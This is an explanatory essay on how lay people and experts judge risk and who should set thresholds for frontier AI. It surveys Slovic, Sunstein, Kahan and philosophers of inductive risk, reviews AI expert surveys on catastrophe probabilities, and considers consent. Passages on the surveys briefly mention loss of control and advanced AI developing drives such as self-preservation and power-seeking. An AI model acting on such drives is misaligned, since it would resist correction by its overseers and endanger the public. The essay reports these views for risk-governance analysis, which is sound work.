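| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
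|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Two of the three lay groups in this study ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, the club members ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. People who cite the study often leave out the club members and say that the public ranked nuclear power first. Lay people and experts agreed fairly well about cars, guns and cigarettes, which kill the most people. The samples were very small and unrepresentative. The experts included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, so the study can't show how nuclear engineers would have compared with the public.

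The League members and students had just called nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, yet their typical estimate of its deaths in an average year was between 20 and 30, the lowest for any item. The experts' risk rankings closely followed the statistics on yearly deaths, with a correlation of 0.92, while the lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. The lay groups evidently meant something by "risk" besides the number of deaths in a normal year.

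Participants' view of nuclear power's risk partly reflected the chance of an abnormally bad year. When asked about a particularly disastrous year, they typically multiplied their estimate of nuclear deaths by about 100, far more than for most other items. That still came to only two or three thousand deaths, compared with the roughly 50,000 Americans who died on the roads each year. Some participants expected a far worse accident than the typical answer implied, but deaths alone, even in a disaster, do not seem to explain the ranking.

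Slovic and his colleagues found more of the explanation in how people rated the qualities of each hazard. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two main factors. A hazard scores high on the first, "dread" risk, if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, potentially catastrophic, fatal, unfair in whom it harms, or dangerous to future generations. It scores high on the second, "unknown" risk, if people see it as new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and cars scored low.

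Of the two factors, the dread score better predicted how risky lay people considered a technology and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Frontier AI would probably score high on both factors, at least for harms such as loss of control. If so, the public may rate it riskier than any forecast of deaths would suggest, and specialists will have to decide whether to treat that as a mistake.

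### Values or blunders

Slovic did not think specialists should decide. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. He thought lay people often have the facts wrong but have a richer idea of risk than experts, because they care about features that a death count leaves out, such as whether a hazard could kill thousands at once or fall on people who get no benefit from it. An expert who corrects them by citing average yearly deaths does not address those concerns.

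Sunstein accepted that some of these features deserve weight, but he thought Slovic was too generous. Dread might be a considered judgment that certain deaths are worse than others, or it might just be strong emotion distorting people's sense of probability, and there is good evidence for the second possibility. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance, so people facing 99 times the risk offered less than 50% more. For a $20 loss, which is less upsetting, the figures were $1 and $18. Someone who reasons about AI catastrophe as these people reasoned about shocks will hardly distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk.

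Slovic's own later work also supports Sunstein's position. In an experiment he published with Melissa Finucane and others in 2000, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. They felt better about the technology in general, and this changed their beliefs about the facts. Sunstein argued that governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders", and he expected blunders to be common. It is hard to see what value the people in this experiment were expressing when they lowered their estimates of the risk.

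Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought the rule drew the line in the wrong place. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he described Sunstein as holding an "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to add up costs and benefits but do it badly. That model was a response to an older "rational weigher" model, in which they do it well. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued against both models. They proposed that people judge a risky activity mainly by whether it fits their idea of a good society, then form factual beliefs to match, a habit called cultural cognition. For example, someone who admires markets and established authority will tend to think that industry is safe, while someone who distrusts both will tend to think that it is dangerous.

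In a later experiment, published in 2017, Kahan and three colleagues gave about 1,100 American adults a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get it right, whatever their politics. When the same numbers were about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly those whose side the correct answer favored. The best reasoners were the most divided by politics. They would have been the least divided if lay people disagreed with specialists only because they had not thought hard enough.

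In reply, Sunstein argued in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on human reasoning, rather than an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments color their view of the facts. If the resulting beliefs are false, they are still mistakes. He wrote that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore errors of fact. *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, a later look back at the dispute, quotes this passage and concedes that his position has become the orthodox one in decision science.

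In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) disagreed, arguing that cultural worldviews influence expert risk assessments as well as popular ones, and that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions as products of faulty reasoning.

Sunstein is right on the narrow point. A false belief about how many people a vaccine harms does not become true, or harmless, because it expresses someone's vision of society, and a government that acted on it would be letting some citizens come to harm because of other citizens' values. But Kahan and his colleagues seriously weakened the wider case for specialists. Sunstein can say that experts do what the public would want if it thought more carefully, which is plausible for tornadoes and strokes. It is much less plausible where careful thought makes people disagree more, because there may then be no single thing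 that the public would want.

Sunstein's preferred method, cost-benefit analysis, has a related problem. It puts a price on risk by looking at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or by asking them in surveys what they would pay for safety. Some people refuse to name a price, or give an absurd one, because they reject the idea of buying and selling this kind of protection. Analysts usually throw these answers out. This simplifies the calculation, but it means that specialists who set out to respect people's values ignore the values people won't express in dollars.

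Kahan and colleagues offered Sunstein one defense that he had not relied on. When a dispute about risk becomes a contest over whose way of life the law endorses, experts may prevent conflict by making a dry calculation that leaves that contest out. Kahan and colleagues still hoped for procedures that would be both rational and respectful of different worldviews, but admitted that they would be hard to design.

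### Which disagreements information would settle

One way to sort values from blunders is to imagine that everyone accepts the same facts, and then ask whether they would still disagree.

Much of the error that Lichtenstein and her colleagues found would disappear, since nobody who thought about it would want to keep believing that homicide kills as many people as stroke. But people would need to see the figures, because warning them about bias is not enough. When the researchers told participants which kinds of bias to avoid, their estimates did not improve.

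When an issue becomes a cultural symbol, people also disagree about the facts, and supplying facts may not end the disagreement. In a 2016 Pew survey, 79% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans believed that human activity was warming the climate, although scientists' views were already well known. Such divisions are not inevitable. Climate change was much less partisan in the early 1990s, and there is little cultural conflict in the United States over artificial sweeteners or radiation from mobile phones.

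More information would not settle other disagreements, such as whether a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand spread over a century. Specialists can explain what the choice involves, but their training does not make them better at choosing. When they rank hazards by yearly deaths, they treat the two cases as equally bad, and they may not notice that they have taken a side.

The case for specialists is therefore strongest where there are good statistics and people share a goal, and it is weaker for AI. Lichtenstein and her colleagues could check their participants' answers against official records of deaths, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and AI experts disagree widely about how likely these catastrophes are. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people even in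 older fields, partly because few studies had tested experts on questions with known answers. Specialists almost certainly know more than the public about what a model can do and how its safeguards fail, but it is less clear that they are much better at estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

AI risk has not yet become a partisan issue as climate change has. Ron DeSantis and Bernie Sanders both attacked Altman for his remark about accepting bad things, which would be surprising if the usual cultural divisions applied. So for now, information might bring people closer to agreement on the facts. If AI becomes a symbol of political loyalty, the argument for an insulated body will get stronger, but people will also grow more suspicious of its members.

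### What AI specialists say

AI specialists do not seem eager to decide alone. The most detailed evidence comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a survey that Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran with the OECD in autumn 2024. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest AI researchers, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered several kinds of threshold, including limits on risk, capability and the computing power used in training.

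| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should provide input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
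| | Civil society organizations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organizations | 1.19 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

Participants gave the lowest score of all 98 statements to the one that companies alone should set thresholds, though companies mostly do set them. They were much less opposed to governments acting alone, but still disagreed on balance. Nearly all agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process, with an average score of 1.54.

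The survey is weaker evidence about independent specialists, because none of its statements proposed that an expert commission should set thresholds. The closest one proposed basing risk thresholds on surveys of how much risk a diverse set of experts considers acceptable. The experts surveyed mildly approved of this (0.63), about as much as they approved of borrowing limits from other industries, such as nuclear power (0.61), or using cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

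A fourth possible basis for risk thresholds came last, at −0.02. Experts were rating a statement about revealed preferences, meaning the risks that people seem to accept in common activities such as driving. This is Starr's method. Participants may have doubted, with some reason, that much can be inferred about a person's attitude to AI from her driving habits. A chart in the survey labels this basis "people's preferences", but the score doesn't show that experts were indifferent to what people want, or that they rejected opinion polls or votes, which the statement did not mention.

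The public came last among the proposed sources of input, although its score of 0.66 was positive. Some participants worried that members of the public, including those most affected, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much, which is a milder form of the claim about lay error. The gap between the public's score and the 1.04 for the people most affected is harder to interpret. Separating the two groups makes sense for a biased hiring system, which harms some groups more than others, but not for a catastrophe that could reach anyone, because the two groups are then the same people.

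Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. Only about 125 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds and who should provide input. Those who belonged to the OECD's network had already joined a body that brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society, so their support for panels is not very surprising. The result about companies is more secure, since a sample would have to be very unusual to produce a score of −1.43 if support were the general view.

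In another survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing AI risks. One measure was for a third party, such as a standards body or regulator, to set limits on risk or capability. If a model crossed them, the company would have to stop development or deployment at once. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would reduce risk effectively, depending on which of four kinds of harm they were considering, and 97% thought it technically feasible. Somewhat more, between 62% and 87%, agreed that having outsiders audit models before release would be effective.

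Uuk and colleagues warn that experts in their survey could agree that a measure would reduce risk and still oppose it as too costly. They also asked participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator oversaw them. Advocates of delegation have to show that such a regulator can exist, and the survey can't help them do so because it assumes one. The sample also probably leaned towards caution. A quarter of those invited completed the survey, and about 80% of respondents worked in universities or non-profit organizations, while only 8% worked in industry.

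AI specialists who recommend wide participation may not have ordinary citizens in mind. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments and companies to set thresholds "through multi-stakeholder deliberations". They consulted representatives of academia, industry, civil society and government on their own recommendations, at a round table in Berkeley and an online workshop. Most people at such meetings are specialists in some field. They can challenge one another's estimates, and having different employers helps with conflicts of interest. But nobody elected them or drew their names by lot, and a panel of such people would still leave the decision to specialists.

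## Value judgements inside technical estimates

One compromise, which standard risk management follows in theory, is for specialists to estimate the risk and for a parliament or the people at risk to decide whether to accept it. This works only if specialists can estimate the risk without making value judgments, and philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether they can.

### How much evidence is enough

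The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that they cannot in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It goes like this:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
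5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.
6. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared a manufacturer checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with one checking that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Both can use the same statistics, but the drug manufacturer will want much more evidence because the consequences of being wrong are worse. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be, before starting their first reactor, that it would not run out of control.

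Even scientists who don't let their preferences shape their beliefs have to make a value judgement, because with a fixed amount of evidence, any standard that makes false alarms rarer will make missed dangers more common. A safety team that announces "this model does not give attackers serious help" has settled on some balance between the two errors, and the test results cannot determine what that balance should be.

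### Just report the probability

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected the first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. His main reason was that different people use the same finding for different purposes. Someone about to inject children with a vaccine needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than someone about to inject laboratory animals, so no single standard of acceptance can be right for both.

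Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey could answer that being 3% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's own confidence. Jeffrey's position seems stronger, since a weather forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain without deciding whether anyone should carry an umbrella.

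A simple AI example shows what Jeffrey's division of labor would achieve. A company has to release or withhold a new model. Let p be the probability that the model would give attackers serious help, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit lost by withholding a model that would have been safe, with H and B in the same units. Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × H. Withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, because the company gives up B only if the model was safe. Withholding is therefore better when

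p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

Suppose Ana and Ben both put B at 10 and accept the specialists' estimate that p is 3%. Ana thinks the harm would be 1,000, and Ben thinks it would be 100.

| | Ana (H = 1,000) | Ben (H = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable p | 10 / 1,010, about 1% | 10 / 110, about 9% |
| Expected loss from releasing | 30 | 3 |
| Expected loss from withholding | 9.7 | 9.7 |
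| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

Further tests would end Ana and Ben's disagreement only if they moved the estimate of p below 1% or above 9%. Ana and Ben may differ over H partly because Ana expects more deaths. But they may also expect the same number of deaths and disagree about how much worse those deaths are when a company imposes them on people who gain nothing. A specialist who reports that "the model is safe enough" has sided with Ben, whereas reporting "3%" would let both of them decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable.

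The formula leaves out several considerations, including who bears the harm and whether the company could release the model to a few customers first. It also requires a very low probability when the harm is extreme. If H is 1,000,000, the highest acceptable p is about 1 in 100,000, and no one has a test that can distinguish a model with that probability from one with ten times that probability.

### Where the 3% comes from

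Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, reopened the debate in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and decide what counts as evidence. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Some slides were borderline, and counting them as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. Reporting a probability does not remove this choice, because the probability depends on how many slides are counted as cancer.

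In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allowed values an indirect role, in which a scientist asks for stronger evidence because a mistake would kill people, but ruled out a direct role, in which a scientist rejects a result because they dislike it or because it would cost their employer money.

The estimate that Ana and Ben both accepted depends on many choices of this kind, including which tests to use. A written exam on virology is cheap and quick, but a model can pass it without being much use in a laboratory. A trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the real task is more informative, but it may take months, and a company that waits for it delays any good the model would do.

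Someone also had to decide which kinds of attacker to consider. A model might help a complete beginner only slightly but save a trained biologist several months of work. If the testers recruit only beginners, they will miss the second danger. The choice of baseline also affects p, because the same performance looks more alarming when compared with a search engine than with a rival's model.

Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out the capability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. A team that stops after 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and could then truthfully report that the model never succeeded. An attacker who can try 200 times, and can recognize success, has about a 98% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). How long the team should keep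 testing depends on the cost of testing and on how much harm could follow from missing the capability, and only the first of these is a technical matter.

A public body could take over some of these choices. For example, it could tell companies to assume an attacker with a biology degree and a certain budget, and to run enough tests to detect a success rate of a certain size. The public body would then be making the largest value judgments, but testers would still make hundreds of small ones, such as whether a half-correct answer counts as a success, because nobody can hold a public consultation on each one.

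### Saying less, with more certainty

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, defended value-free advice in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He proposed that scientists weaken their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. A scientist who estimates p at 3% could say instead that it lies between 0.5% and 5%, that it would be about 3% if attackers resembled the volunteers in the trial, or merely that nobody can rule out serious help to attackers. Betz argued that a claim weakened in this way can become as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on in any decision, however much is at stake, so the scientist does not have to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

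Betz took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model because it states how uncertain each of its findings is. Other philosophers doubted that this solved the problem. Katie Steele had pointed out in 2012 that advisers often have to fit their beliefs into a standard vocabulary. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An expert whose view is vague has to round it up or down, and which way is safer depends on the consequences.

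Stephen John, replying to Betz in 2015, argued that insisting on near-certainty before speaking is a choice that needs an ethical justification. Its drawback is that advice leaves out poorly understood dangers. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range excluded possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand them well enough to estimate them. A reader who missed this caveat would have taken 59 centimeters for the worst case.

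Betz's approach is still more honest than giving a single figure and hiding the choices behind it, but its usefulness for AI depends on how wide a range specialists must give to be honest. If they say that p lies between 0.5% and 5%, Ben can release the model in good conscience, because the whole range is below his limit of 9%. Ana's limit of 1% falls inside the range, so she learns almost nothing about what to do. If the honest range is 0.1% to 20%, neither of them can use it.

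### What AI experts say the risk is

Individual experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe cover almost the entire scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. In autumn 2026, several people from the leading companies gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

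Such figures are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because journalists and campaigners choose whom to interview. Irving spoke in a series of videos by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's Czech account, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the series' makers admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

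AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers more systematically since 2016. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Some estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and each respondent saw at most one.

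| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Yet researchers asked the narrower question gave a median estimate twice as high. AI Impacts had found the same gap in 2022, so it is probably not a fluke. Perhaps this is the availability heuristic again, and the mention of control brought a vivid story to mind. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much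 lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about AI advances, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

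The same researchers split almost evenly on what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Some of this disagreement must reflect different estimates of the risk, but some very likely comes from the kind of difference that divides Ana and Ben.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way makes it seem a more serious prospect than it is. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, complained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate her methods. At University College London (UCL), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future.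 They instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people write whatever they liked.

In summer 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analyzed 4,260 sets of answers. Only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Most (87%) thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

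The 3% figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories, which is the same problem Douglas describes with the liver slides. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together the three would make up at most 8.4%, roughly level with misinformation. The total could be lower, because some answers fell into more than one category. Even at 8.4%, over nine in ten researchers were most worried about something else.

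The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts one. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of eventual disaster and still worry more about the fake videos already circulating. In the AI Impacts survey, too, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals.

Field tried to find out why experts disagree about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (10%) replied. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Average agreement with the second statement was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

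Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other that advanced AI will develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety research, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. He concludes that better explanations might help. But people who were already worried are also more likely to read about safety, so the survey can't show that reading causes the worry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

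Two panels in the past year asked for more exact forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel's experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

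The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave it 70%. Members of the public gave it 35%, the lowest estimate of the three groups, which is not what one would expect from the older research on nuclear power.

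Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safety measures in place, they still put five of the 24 above 10%.

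### Why the answers do not line up

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, from Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts 2024, from Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers | 10% | The same | Median 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | 7.6% | Their greatest worry | 3% name existential risk |
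| Field | 111 AI experts | 10% | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agree |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk | Delphi panel | Catastrophe from each of 24 risks within five years | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Standing expert panel | Panel | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |

The three figures of 10% in the last column describe different events, so they don't show that the typical expert puts the risk at about 10%. Humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone dying, and a plague could kill a tenth of the population without ending civilization. A five-year forecast is also a much stronger claim than one with no deadline.

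Even the definition of "catastrophe" involves a value judgment. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale harm to things such as democracy. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be at least a hundred times as bad as losing $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the same $100 billion alongside 50 deaths. Neither group claimed that the harms it listed were equally bad, and Saeri and colleagues say theirs may not be. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line, which they chose only for convenience.

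These warnings matter when someone uses the figures to judge what risk is acceptable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study for general readers, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years as "intolerable". That is surely true of a million deaths, but much less clear for a loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, and people still live on the Gulf Coast despite the risk of hurricanes.

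The samples also differ. AI Impacts and UCL surveyed people who publish on AI, most of whom do not study catastrophes. The Delphi study drew on people who work on AI risk and governance, and they may have chosen that work because they were worried. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because their employers publish less than they used to. These researchers know the most capable models best and have the most money at stake. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive self-improvement by AI than researchers at the companies were.

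Response rates were between 7.6% and 15%, so the views of most researchers who were emailed are unknown. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, but so may enthusiastic ones. A public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, is an extreme example of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The organizers had also changed the question's wording slightly.

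### Deciding without an agreed estimate

None of these surveys measured Ana and Ben's p, the chance that one particular model will help attackers, and experts may agree more on a narrow question they can partly test. But suppose their estimates of p were spread out as the AI Impacts answers were in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Ben's limit is 9%, so he should release the model if he goes by the median and withhold it if he goes by the mean. Someone who trusts every expert equally and wants the lowest expected loss should use the mean, because high estimates contribute most of the expected harm. But that lets a few very pessimistic experts decide whether the model goes on sale.

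This weakens the specialists' claim to decide, which rested on their getting the facts right more often than other people. When their estimates differ this much, most of them must be badly wrong, and nobody can yet tell which. Whoever appoints an expert commission on AI could also largely determine its conclusions by picking members from one of Field's clusters. Grace and colleagues note in the experts' defense that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate, which is true when the errors are independent and cancel out. Averaging is less reassuring when a change of wording can double the median, because many people are then making the same error.

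Disagreement among experts makes things harder for the public too. Citizens could decide to accept a risk of at most 1%, then find that half the experts place a model above that limit and half below it. Lay people are badly placed to judge which experts deserve more trust, because that is itself a difficult technical question. A limit on risk is of little use without a rule for what happens when experts disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

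Such a rule could require a company to withhold a model unless nearly all the experts consulted put its risk below the limit, which would block many harmless models. Or it could let the company release the model unless most of them put its risk above the limit, which would let through some dangerous ones. Choosing between these rules is Rudner's fourth step on a larger scale, since the right answer depends on which mistake would be worse and for whom. Specialists can estimate how often each rule would go wrong, though not very well. But they have no special knowledge of which mistake other people would rather live with, and the less they agree about p, the more the decision depends on that preference.

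## Whether people must agree to the risks imposed on them

Specialists could simply ask people which mistakes they would rather live with. Many critics of the AI companies think someone is obliged to ask, and that a company wrongs the people it endangers when it doesn't, even if nothing goes wrong. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on another person owes that person a justification.
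2. Knowing more about the risk than she does is not a justification.
3. AI developers impose serious risks on people who neither chose those risks nor control them.
4. Those people must therefore have a say in whether developers may impose the risks.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a developer might owe everyone a good reason for imposing a risk, and have one, without having asked anybody. To show that people should also have a say in the decision, the argument needs another premise, perhaps that nobody can tell whether a reason is good enough for other people without giving them a chance to reject it.

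### What insiders say the odds are

The third premise is partly a factual claim, and its supporters usually quote people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. That phrase could cover disasters well short of extinction.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by building machines they sincerely believed could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger supported him and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Salon, which reports both statements, says Hubinger works at OpenAI, but his remarks read like those of an Anthropic employee. He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI systems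 far more capable than people.

Anthropic has also warned its future shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters found the warning in the draft prospectus for the company's planned share offering, as Common Dreams recounts. Lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely those risks are. But it makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know about them.

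Salon's writer suspects that such warnings are partly marketing, because a company that says its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. This is probably partly true of executives, but it's a poor explanation of why someone would resign. A better reason to treat these figures with caution is that they are personal opinions about the whole industry over several years, and nobody has measured how much risk any one release adds.

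The third premise can still hold even if the risk is greatly exaggerated, though. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive would still be a serious risk to impose, and people could not protect themselves from it by avoiding AI products.

### The patient and the surgeon

Supporters of the argument often compare the public to a patient. Doctors once decided for their patients on the assumption that "doctor knows best". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the requirement of consent replaced that assumption during the 20th century. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi medical experiments, called the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential".

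A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows the odds much better. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and researchers need participants' consent for a drug trial even when the drug would help many people. The consent requirement evidently has some purpose besides producing the best medical results.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives another reason to accept the second premise. He argues that for a lay person, the largest part of the risk may be the possibility that the experts are wrong, which the experts' own probability estimate leaves out. He imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse.

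The analogy with medical consent fails when one decision applies to everyone. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing the next patient from having one, but a company can't release a model that endangers only the people who agreed to it. Hansson (2006) argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that informed consent is the wrong concept for decisions that deal with affected people as a group.

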